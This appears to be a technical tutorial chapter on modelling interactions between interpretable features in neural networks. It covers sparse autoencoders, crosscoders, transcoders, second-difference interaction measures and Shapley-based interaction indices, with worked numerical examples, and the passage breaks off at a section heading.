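# Modelling interactions between interpretable features in neural networks

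## Features, feature dictionaries and the layers that combine them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. At each step, a network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Researchers have built tools that break these lists into features, which are directions that represent something a person can describe, such as "first name" or "past tense". Researchers who study feature interactions examine how the network combines these features. Two features can have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a list of active features does not show when this happens.

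Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes every token position through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position. Because a list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, we can talk about directions in that space.

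### How a transformer moves and changes information

The main activations to keep in mind are those of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this view of the architecture. If h is the residual stream, one transformer layer performs two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

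h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so whatever layer 3 adds is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds its negative. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. For a fixed input, this step is close to a linear map plus a constant, so analysts usually fold it into the neighbouring weights.

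An MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the input weights of one neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and adds a constant, its bias. ReLU then sets the result to zero if it is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The matching column of W₂ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of its output. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many current models use more elaborate units, such as the gated variant SwiGLU in Llama 3, but interactions can be explained with the least algebra using ReLU.

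Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each contains several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. A head has a query-key part that determines where to look. It computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it may read, and the dot product of query and key gives that position a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights A₁, A₂, … that sum to one. The value-output part determines what to carry:

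output = O · V · (A₁h₁ + A₂h₂ + …)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at the positions the head reads, the matrix V extracts some of their content, and the matrix O writes it into the stream at the current position. In an induction head, a well-studied type, the query-key part finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the value-output part raises the probability that this token comes next. The output is linear in the activations if the attention weights A are held constant, but A itself depends on the activations in a highly nonlinear way.

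### Why features are directions, and why there are so many

Some neurons represent one thing, but most neurons in language models seem not to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and because of them the field moved from studying single neurons to studying directions across many neurons.

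The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the concept's strength on a given input is roughly how far the activation extends along that direction. In its strong form the hypothesis covers the whole activation:

h ≈ u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + uₘdₘ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and uᵢ its strength. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out, the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input text.

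*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds good support for a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that some concepts have linear representations. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation often shifts the model's behaviour in the expected way. The survey also lists counterexamples to the strong version, including nonlinear interactions between features. It treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that works in some settings, which seems about right.

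In the sum above, m is usually much larger than d. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Superposition is a network's use of these extra directions to represent more than d features. In the 2022 toy models, a small network had to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

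Superposition causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Sparsity limits this interference because rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear readout can filter out much of what remains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case with two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. It is still a hypothesis that large language models rely on superposition to the same degree, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

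### Learning a dictionary

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from data. The result is a feature dictionary, and the usual tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

u = ReLU(E h + c)

ĥ = D u + b

The encoder turns the activation h into a list u of feature strengths, most of them zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, and the decoder adds them up, each multiplied by its strength, to give the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts E, c, D and b to minimise

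‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

averaged over a great many activations. The squared distance rewards accuracy, the sum of strengths penalises features for being active, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The columns of D usually have to keep length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions, with no gain in sparsity. Some newer variants drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest strengths.

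An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer from those same activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied SAEs to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

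A case small enough to work by hand has three features in two dimensions:

- "first name", with direction (1, 0)
- "past tense", with direction (0, 1)
- "French text", with direction (−0.6, −0.8)

Suppose the rows of the encoder equal these directions and every bias is zero. A token with "first name" at strength 3 and "past tense" at strength 1 has the activation (3, 1). The encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each direction and gets 3, 1 and −2.6. The −2.6 comes entirely from interference, and ReLU sets it to zero. The decoder then computes 3 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1) = (3, 1), which reconstructs the activation exactly.

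Suppose the input is a French first name, with "first name" at 3 and "French text" at 1. The activation is (3, 0) + (−0.6, −0.8) = (2.4, −0.8). The dot products are 2.4, −0.8 and −0.8, so only "first name" is nonzero after the ReLU, and its strength is 2.4 instead of the true value of 3. The reconstruction is (2.4, 0). The encoder has missed "French text" even though the dictionary contains the right direction for it. If French names are rare in the training data, such a miss adds little to the average error, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to correct it.

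### Crosscoders and transcoders

An SAE covers one layer. A feature that persists through twenty layers therefore turns up as twenty entries in twenty separate dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder to remove this duplication. With superscripts that number the layers (they are not powers), it computes

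u = ReLU(E¹h¹ + E²h² + … + Eᴸhᴸ + c)

ĥˡ = Dˡu + bˡ for each layer l

A crosscoder learns to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once from a single vector u of feature strengths, shared across the whole network, using a separate decoder for each layer. The sparsity penalty multiplies each strength by the summed lengths of that feature's direction vectors across the layers. A feature can point in a different direction at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that most directions drift substantially across layers but are far more stable than expected by chance.

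In practice, layers share crosscoder features less than the equations suggest. *fmxcoders* (ICML 2026) reports that standard crosscoders spread their decoder weights evenly across layers, but that only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive each feature.

SAEs and the basic crosscoder describe activations and leave out the step that turns one activation into the next. Transcoders, which go back to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), target that step. For an MLP layer with input x and output y,

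u = ReLU(E x + c)

ŷ = D u + b

A transcoder uses the same formula as an SAE, but it learns to reconstruct an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it works as a sparse replacement for the layer. The transcoders that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features each.

All of these dictionaries are approximate, and each is only one of several workable descriptions of an activation. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. They also describe feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with S" fails to activate on the word "short" because a more specific "short" feature has absorbed part of its direction. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close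 to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. After reviewing 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, insist on distinguishing how well a dictionary reconstructs activations from whether the model itself uses the dictionary's features.

### Reconstruction error and ablation

The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the dictionary leaves out. For the French name, it is (2.4, −0.8) − (2.4, 0) = (0, −0.8).

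The length of e does not show how much the missing part matters to the model, so researchers also feed the reconstruction back into the network and measure the damage. The model's loss is a number for how badly it predicts the next token. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a common score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with the layer set to zero − original loss)

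If the loss is 2.0 with the original layer, 6.0 with the layer zeroed and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the score is 1 − 0.4/4.0, or 90%. Errors also build up when dictionaries replace many layers at once. Barez and colleagues describe a test that replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to their own MLP layer and all later ones. The modified model's top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

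Setting a layer to zero is an example of ablation, in which the experimenter removes a feature or component, or replaces it with a fixed value, and observes what changes. The replacement can be zero, the average over many inputs, or the value from a run on an altered prompt, and the result depends on which one the experimenter uses.

Reconstruction error can spoil an ablation. Suppose someone wants to remove "first name" from the French name and sets its strength from 2.4 to 0. If the network then receives the decoder's output, it gets (0, 0). The trace of "French text" has gone too, although nobody meant to touch it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by changing only the feature's own contribution:

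h′ = h + D(u′ − u) = (2.4, −0.8) − 2.4 · (1, 0) = (0, −0.8)

Here u′ is the list of strengths after the edit. The error stays unchanged, so any change in behaviour comes from the edit alone. Even if ablating a feature changes nothing, the model may still use that feature, because a second pathway may do the same job.

### A sum, read by layers that are not linear

The decoders of the SAE, the crosscoder and the transcoder all multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add the results. They have no term for two features occurring together, though some newer dictionaries add one. This would do no harm if the next layer were linear. A matrix W applied to u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ gives u₁Wd₁ + u₂Wd₂, so one could study each feature's effect separately and add the effects together.

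ReLU is not additive. Suppose "first name" contributes 3 to a neuron's input and "past tense" contributes −2, with no bias. The neuron outputs ReLU(3) = 3 for "first name" alone and ReLU(−2) = 0 for "past tense" alone. With both present, it outputs ReLU(1) = 1, rather than the sum of 3. Attention is not additive either. A query-key score multiplies features at one position by features at another, and softmax then makes each weight depend on all the other scores.

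A transcoder has the same problem because, although its output is a sum, each strength in that sum comes from a ReLU whose input already mixes the features of earlier layers. The linear interaction assumption treats the nonlinear layers as if they acted on each feature separately. Training an SAE or a standard crosscoder does not enforce this assumption, because the training objective compares activations with their reconstructions and has no term for how the next layer transforms the sum.

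## What it means for two features to interact

A neuron that outputs 3 for "first name" alone, 0 for "past tense" alone and 1 for both together does not add the two effects. The second difference measures how far it departs from adding. Let f be any number that depends on which features are present, such as the output of a neuron or the probability of an answer. Then

second difference = f(A,B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

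where f(A,B) is the value with both features present, f(A) and f(B) are the values with only one of them, and f(neither) is the value with both absent. Everything else about the input stays the same. Two features interact if the second difference is not zero. If it is zero, their effects are additive.

Regrouping the terms makes the formula easier to read:

[f(A,B) − f(B)] − [f(A) − f(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding A when B is present, and the second is the effect when B is absent. The second difference is therefore the amount by which B changes the effect of A. Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so it is also the amount by which A changes the effect of B.

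The last term, f(neither), is easy to forget. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 5 and two features that contribute 3 and 2 to its input. It outputs 5 with neither feature, 8 with only the first, 7 with only the second, and 10 with both. The features add 3 and 2 separately and 5 together, so their effects are additive, and the formula gives 10 − 8 − 7 + 5 = 0. Without the last term it would give −5, because it would subtract the bias twice and add it only once.

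Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) describe the second difference as a discrete version of a second derivative in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. The features in their experiments are parts of the input. For example, in a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews, they removed words by setting their vectors to zero. In a review with the phrase "won't be disappointed", the interaction produced by the negation was 0.778 of the total change in the score. A network that scored each word separately and added up the results would have no interaction there. The same arithmetic applies when A and B are directions in an activation.

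Three logical functions show the range of possible results:

| Features present | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For AND, the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because neither feature changes the output unless the other is present. For OR, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because once one feature is present, adding the other doesn't change the output. XOR is on when exactly one feature is present, so its second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Adding A raises the XOR output by 1 when B is absent and lowers it by 1 when B is present, so B changes the effect of A by −2.

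A positive second difference can be read as "the features reinforce each other" only when their separate effects are also positive. Suppose A and B each lower a score by 2 on their own and by 3 together. The second difference is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, although the features partly duplicate each other. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this pattern in a model of house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the separate effects were negative and the interactions were mostly positive, probably because the features were correlated.

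### One neuron, three cases

A single ReLU neuron can produce a positive interaction, a negative one or none at all:

| Contributions of A and B | Bias | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

With a bias of −4, the neuron works as a soft AND. A's contribution of 3 and B's contribution of 2 are each too small to reach the threshold, but their sum exceeds it by 1. With a bias of 0, the same two contributions add up. If B instead contributes −2, with the bias still at 0, it lowers the output by 2 when A is present but has no effect alone, because the output is already at its minimum of zero.

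The table follows this pattern because ReLU is linear except at zero, where it bends. If the neuron's input is on the same side of zero in all four situations, the second difference is zero. Otherwise, the second difference is positive when the two features' contributions have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

The size of the interaction is also never larger than the smaller of the two features' contributions. Whether or not A is present, adding B moves the output by between zero and B's full contribution, so A cannot change the effect of B by more than that contribution. The same holds with A and B swapped. The interaction metric in *Interactions between crosscoder features* relies on a related bound.

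The second difference depends heavily on the bias. When *Interactions between crosscoder features* measures second differences on real neurons, it correctly sets f(neither) to the ReLU of the bias, but its worked formula for two features omits the bias for simplicity. For contributions of 3 and 2, that formula gives 0 whatever the bias is, so it would miss the soft AND in the top row.

The second difference also depends on how strong the features are on a particular input. If we halve both strengths in the top row, the contributions become 1.5 and 1, the neuron stays at zero in all four situations, and the interaction disappears. So two features can interact on one token but not another, and any general score for the pair has to be an average or a maximum over many tokens.

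### Scale and baseline

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 with neither feature, 0.2 with A, 0.3 with B and 0.6 with both. The second difference is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the features interact. But A doubles the probability whether or not B is present, from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.3 to 0.6, and on a logarithmic scale doubling is the same as adding a constant. The second difference of the log-probabilities is

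log 0.6 − log 0.2 − log 0.3 + log 0.1 = log(0.06 / 0.06) = 0

On a third common scale, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), the second difference is about 0.44. All three results are correct, because whether A and B interact depends on the quantity used to measure their effects.

Researchers often measure f in logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before softmax turns them into probabilities. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026), most of the measured behaviours are differences between two logits. Such a difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Adding a constant to f doesn't change the second difference, and multiplying f by a constant multiplies the second difference by the same constant. But a nonlinear rescaling, such as taking the logarithm, can change whether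 the second difference is zero.

Some interactions keep their sign under any strictly increasing rescaling of the output. Such a rescaling turns the outputs 0 and 1 of a logical function into some p and some larger q. The second difference for AND is then q − p − p + p = q − p, which is still positive. For OR it is p − q and for XOR it is 2(p − q), both still negative. An interaction that changes sign or vanishes when measured in logits instead of probabilities is a weaker finding than one that persists, so it seems worth checking both scales.

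The other choice concerns the meaning of "absent". Setting a feature to zero is the obvious option, but one can also set it to its average. Take the soft AND neuron again, with contributions of 3 and 2 and a bias of −4. Suppose both features are active on most inputs, with average contributions of 2.5 and 1.5. If "absent" now means "at its average", the neuron's four outputs are

- neither: ReLU(2.5 + 1.5 − 4) = 0
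- A only: ReLU(3 + 1.5 − 4) = 0.5
- B only: ReLU(2.5 + 2 − 4) = 0.5
- both: ReLU(3 + 2 − 4) = 1

and the second difference is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. With zero as the baseline it was +1. The network and the input are the same in both calculations. Only the comparison has changed, from "what if these features were missing?" to "what if they were at their usual level?"

Dhamdhere and colleagues used both baselines, zero for words and the average over the training data for properties of houses, where zero would often make no sense. The choice matters less for features from a sparse dictionary than this example suggests, because a feature that is active on one token in a thousand has an average close to zero. The two baselines differ substantially for features that are active most of the time.

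The result also depends on what remains when both features are removed. Ma and colleagues leave the rest of the activation in place, including the reconstruction error. They mention an alternative that starts from an all-zero activation and adds only the chosen features. In that case, f(neither) describes the network when it receives only zeros, and f with all chosen features present describes a partial reconstruction instead of the original activation. Leaving the rest in place seems better for questions about what the model does on real inputs. The choice of coordinates, meaning which directions one switches on and off, also affects the result.

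### Co-occurrence, similar directions and interference

Three other relations between features are easy to confuse with interaction.

Two features co-occur when they tend to be active on the same tokens. Whether they interact depends instead on how the network combines them. For example, "Spanish text" and "accented letter" might often be active together, but if they contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron with no bias, they do not interact, because the neuron adds them. Two features that almost never appear together may still interact strongly when they do, though an average over ordinary text would barely reflect this.

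*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that interaction and co-occurrence differ in practice. It describes an SAE whose decoder has extra terms for pairs and triples of features. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the learned strength of each pair term had a correlation of 0.06 with the number of times the two features were active together in a million texts. For the covariance between the features of an ordinary SAE, the correlation with co-occurrence was 0.82. The low figure is encouraging because it rules out that the pair terms merely copy the co-occurrence counts. It doesn't show that they represent something real, since meaningless weights would also be uncorrelated with co-occurrence. Evidence that they do has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the pairs themselves.

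The similarity of two features' directions doesn't determine whether they interact. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by their lengths, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Suppose a neuron reads only the first coordinate, with no bias, and the features have strengths of 3 and 2. They contribute 3 and 1.92, and the neuron outputs 4.92 when both are active. This is the sum of its outputs for each feature alone, so there is no interaction. Now take "first name" at (1, 0) and "past tense" at (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. A neuron with input weights (1, −2) receives 3 from "first name" at strength 3 and −2 from "past tense" at strength 1. This is the earlier case with a second difference of −2, so the features interact. Perpendicular features can interact as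 strongly as any others because the neuron's weights combine them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* ranked pairs of crosscoder features by cosine similarity and mostly found near-duplicates that were active on the same tokens. Pairs with a high interaction score did not need to have similar meanings.

Interference from superposition is also distinct from interaction. When "French text", at (−0.6, −0.8), and "past tense" are both at strength 1, a readout along "past tense" gives 0.2 instead of 1. That is a large error, but it is not an interaction:

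0.2 − 1 − (−0.8) + 0 = 0

The readout is linear, and "French text" shifts it by −0.8 whatever else is present.

If a ReLU follows, the readout becomes 1 for "past tense" alone, 0 for "French text" alone and 0.2 for both, so the second difference is 0.2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.8. The ReLU removes the interference from inputs where only "French text" is present, but this creates an interaction on inputs where both features are present. Networks that store many features in superposition should therefore contain many interactions of this kind, which result from crowded storage rather than a useful combination of the two concepts. Distinguishing them from a neuron that detects French verbs in the past tense requires looking at what the interaction does, because the second difference alone is not enough.

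### Three places where additivity can fail

The definition leaves f open, and researchers who speak of feature interactions have applied it at different points in the network.

The activation itself may not be a sum of features. Here f is a vector, and so is the second difference. Koromilas and colleagues give the example of "Starbucks". If "star" and "coffee" each had a direction and the network only added them, the result would look the same as for a text that mentions a star and some coffee. If the activation for "Starbucks" also contains a vector pointing towards "brand", which neither feature supplies alone, that extra vector is the second difference.

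An ordinary SAE can get around this by learning a separate "Starbucks" feature. The activation is then a sum of features again, and the reconstruction may be excellent, but the dictionary no longer shows any connection to "star" or "coffee". Whether additivity fails here therefore depends partly on the dictionary, because a large enough one can hide almost any combination by giving it its own feature.

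Even if the activation is an exact sum, the next layer may not act additively on it. All the ReLU examples above are cases of this, where f is the output of one neuron. The linear interaction assumption concerns how the next layer acts on the activation.

Finally, the two features may have a non-additive effect on the model's behaviour. In this case f is a logit, a probability or some other property of the output, many layers after the features.

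Results do not carry over automatically from one of these points to another. Suppose one neuron receives 3 from A and −2 from B, and a second neuron receives −3 and 2, both without a bias:

| Features present | First neuron | Second neuron | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B only | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron has a second difference of −2. If the layer's output is the first neuron minus the second, the interactions cancel, and the output has a second difference of 1 − 3 + 2 + 0 = 0. A researcher would therefore report two strong interactions after examining the neurons but none after examining the output.

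Two features can also have additive effects on the log-odds but interact in the probabilities. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are −4 with neither feature, −2 with either one alone and 0 with both, which is exactly additive. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and their second difference of about 0.28 comes entirely from the final conversion to probabilities.

### More than two features

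We can add a third feature, E, that contributes 4 to the soft AND neuron and keep the bias at −4. When E is absent, A and B have a second difference of +1, as before. When E is present, the neuron outputs 0 for E alone, 3 for E and A, 2 for E and B, and 5 for all three, so the second difference of A and B is 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. This is because E brings the neuron to its threshold, so the contributions of A and B add.

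E has changed the interaction between A and B by 0 − 1 = −1. This number is the third difference, and it stands to the second difference as the second difference stands to a single effect. The pattern continues for any set S of features, measured with a set T of other features present:

Δ(S | T) = the sum, over every subset W of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |W|) · f(T and W present)

|S| is the number of features in S. For one feature, the formula gives its plain effect. For two, it gives the second difference, which has four terms, and for three, the third difference, which has eight. Each additional feature doubles the number of terms.

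Interaction order is the number of features that must be present together for an effect to appear. A function that equals a constant c when A, B and E are all present, and 0 otherwise, is a pure interaction of order three. Testing each pair with the third feature absent gives a second difference of zero, so the function appears to have no effect. A search limited to pairs can therefore miss an effect if it uses only one background.

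On the other hand, using every possible background gives a pair a different second difference for each one. The Shapley-Taylor index averages them into a single number. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For a pair A and B out of n features, Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the formula

I(A,B) = (2/n) · Σ Δ(A,B | T) / choose(n − 1, |T|)

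The sum runs over every set T of the other features, and choose(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to pick |T| items out of n − 1. Equivalently, the index is the average, over all orderings of the features, of the second difference of A and B, computed with the features that come before both of them as the background. The index assigns each single feature its effect in isolation, which for A is f(A) − f(neither).

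With two features in total, T must be the empty set. The factor in front is 2/2 = 1 and the divisor is choose(1, 0) = 1, so the index equals the second difference.

For the neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and 4, the index for A and B is (2/3) · (1/1 + 0/2) = 2/3. The second difference of A and E is 3 without B and 2 with it, so their index is (2/3) · (3 + 2/2) = 8/3. The second difference of B and E is 2 without A and 1 with it, so their index is 5/3. Each feature has zero effect on its own. The three indices sum to 5, which is the output with all features minus the output with none.

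This last property, called efficiency, holds in general for the sum of the indices of all single features and pairs. To achieve it, the index splits the three-way effect of −1 equally among the three pairs. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, lacks this property because it assigns each pair half of a three-way effect, so the three shares add up to one and a half times the effect.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, divide the same total differently. They look for the best approximation to f that uses only a constant, one number per feature and one number per pair. The approximation has to be exact when no features or all features are present, and as close as possible, in a weighted average, for every set in between. For two features, the pair's number is again the second difference. For the three-feature neuron, the results are:

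| | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| each single feature | 0 | 1/6 |
| A and B | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A and E | 8/3 | 5/2 |
| B and E | 5/3 | 3/2 |
| total | 5 | 5 |

Two indices can even disagree about whether an interaction is positive or negative. Tsai and colleagues describe a job for eleven people that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit of output, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. Shapley-Taylor assigns every person 0, because nobody produces anything alone, and must then assign each pair +0.1 to reach the correct total. This makes working together look beneficial, despite the friction. Faith-Shap assigns about 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the actual 1 and −0.1.

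Shapley-Taylor's single-feature numbers are easy to interpret, because each is the feature's effect with all others off. But a network with all the chosen features off is in an unusual state, and it seems unwise to rely on that state so heavily. Faith-Shap uses every combination of features, which makes it the more natural choice for approximating a model's overall behaviour. The two methods agree whenever f contains no interactions among more than two features.

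### How many candidates there are

The main crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* is small, with 1,536 features, but these form 1,536 · 1,535 / 2 = 1,178,880 pairs and about 603 million triples. The 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form almost 580 trillion pairs.

Few of the possible feature combinations matter on any one token. The small crosscoder keeps 20 features active per token on average, and 20 features form only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Even 300 active features form fewer than 45,000 pairs. A real input supplies the value f(A,B) only when A and B are both active. For any other pair, the experimenter would have to insert a feature that the input did not produce.

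The number of backgrounds is the harder problem. Computing the second differences of all 190 pairs with the other active features removed requires 211 values of f, one for the empty set, 20 for single features and 190 for pairs. The exact Shapley-Taylor index requires f for every subset of the 20 features, which is 1,048,576 values for a single token. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orders to save time. In their language experiments, they first used a faster method to find the few most influential words and then computed the exact index for only those words. This makes the calculation feasible, but it can miss features that have little influence separately and a great deal together.

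## Why a list of features does not explain a computation

A feature dictionary would be enough to explain a layer if two assumptions held. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the activation contains the quantities the model uses as a sum of directions. If a model uses the areas of circles, the activation should contain the area itself, not just a radius from which a later layer could compute it. The second, the linear interaction assumption, is that the nonlinear layers act on a sum of features roughly as they act on each feature separately.

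If both hold, understanding the layer is manageable. For the small crosscoder, one could test each of the 1,536 features alone and add up the results to predict the effect of any combination. If the linear interaction assumption fails, these predictions can be wrong for every input on which two or more features are active, which is nearly every input in real text.

A low reconstruction error on its own is only weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. A dictionary with a positive and a negative direction along each axis reconstructs every activation perfectly, whatever the model does. The error is informative only if few features are active at a time and people can describe them.

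Even a perfect reconstruction with a few meaningful features does not show whether the linear interaction assumption holds. Replacing the next layer with a completely different one would not change an SAE's reconstruction error. Loss recovered does depend on the later layers, but a perfect reconstruction scores 100% whatever those layers compute.

### Two networks with the same features

Suppose two small networks each receive an activation made of feature A, at (1, 0), and feature B, at (0, 1). Their strengths a and b are either 0 or 1. The networks compute

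AND: ReLU(a + b − 1)

XOR: ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

If one network computes AND and another computes XOR on the same inputs, the same dictionary fits both without error. Its two directions have the same strengths in both networks on every input, so the dictionary doesn't show which network computes which function.

Switching on one feature at a time distinguishes these two networks, because A alone gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second, but it doesn't distinguish all networks. A third network, ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), computes OR. It gives the same output as the XOR network for neither feature, for A alone and for B alone. They differ only when both features are on, where OR gives 1 and XOR gives 0. Single-feature tests also can't distinguish the AND network from one that always outputs zero.

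*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines an explanation as a circuit, which is a part of the network, together with a mapping from its activations to the values of high-level variables. Running a step of the network and then applying the mapping must give the same result as applying the mapping first and then running the high-level algorithm. In the example, the dictionary supplies the mapping, which turns the activation (1, 1) into "A present, B present", but it does not supply the algorithm. A guess of OR for the XOR network would pass this test on three of the four inputs.

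Something similar happens in trained networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to classify two properties of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It got both right on new data, and its final layer used both in the same way. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. In a comparison of activations, this network looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy task and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. So similar activations are a poor guide to whether two networks compute the same thing.

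Conversely, networks that compute the same function can have quite different activations. XOR also equals ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). In this version, the two hidden neurons output (0, 0) when neither feature is present and when both are. In the earlier version, they output (1, 0) for A alone and for B alone. Each network discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no function can map either network's hidden activations to the other's. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this makes nonlinear features harder to find by comparing networks.

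A list of features may also include information that the network never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between what an observer can decode from an activation and what later layers use. It cites studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require, and in which the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) did not correspond to how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues therefore rank claims about features on a scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

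### The first letter of January

In these toy networks, A and B are part of the same activation. In a transformer, the features that produce an answer may also be at different positions. Given the prompt "The first letter of January is", for example, the model has to produce "J" at the last token, "is". Before the relevant attention layer runs, the activation at "is" may encode that the answer is a first letter, but it can't encode which one, because that information is still at "January".

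A simplified attention head can do the job with three features:

- "first letter wanted", at "is", which goes into the query
- "word being asked about", at "January", which goes into the key
- "starts with J", also at "January", which the value-output part carries over

Suppose "January" gets an attention score of 5 if the query and key features are both present and 0 otherwise, and the other five words always get 0. With both features present, softmax gives "January" a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5), or about 0.97. Otherwise, the weight is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the head writes "J" with a strength equal to this weight, the second difference of the query and key features is

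0.97 − 0.17 − 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.80

If "starts with J" is absent, all four values are zero. The effect therefore has an interaction order of three, and its features are spread over two positions. A dictionary for the layer after this head would list the feature "J" at the position of "is", but it would not show why the head copied the first letter of "January" rather than the first letter of "letter".

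Real models do seem to hold the letter at the word itself. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied a very similar task, in which Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, completes prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". Probes could identify the letter from the activation at "dog".

### Giving every combination its own feature

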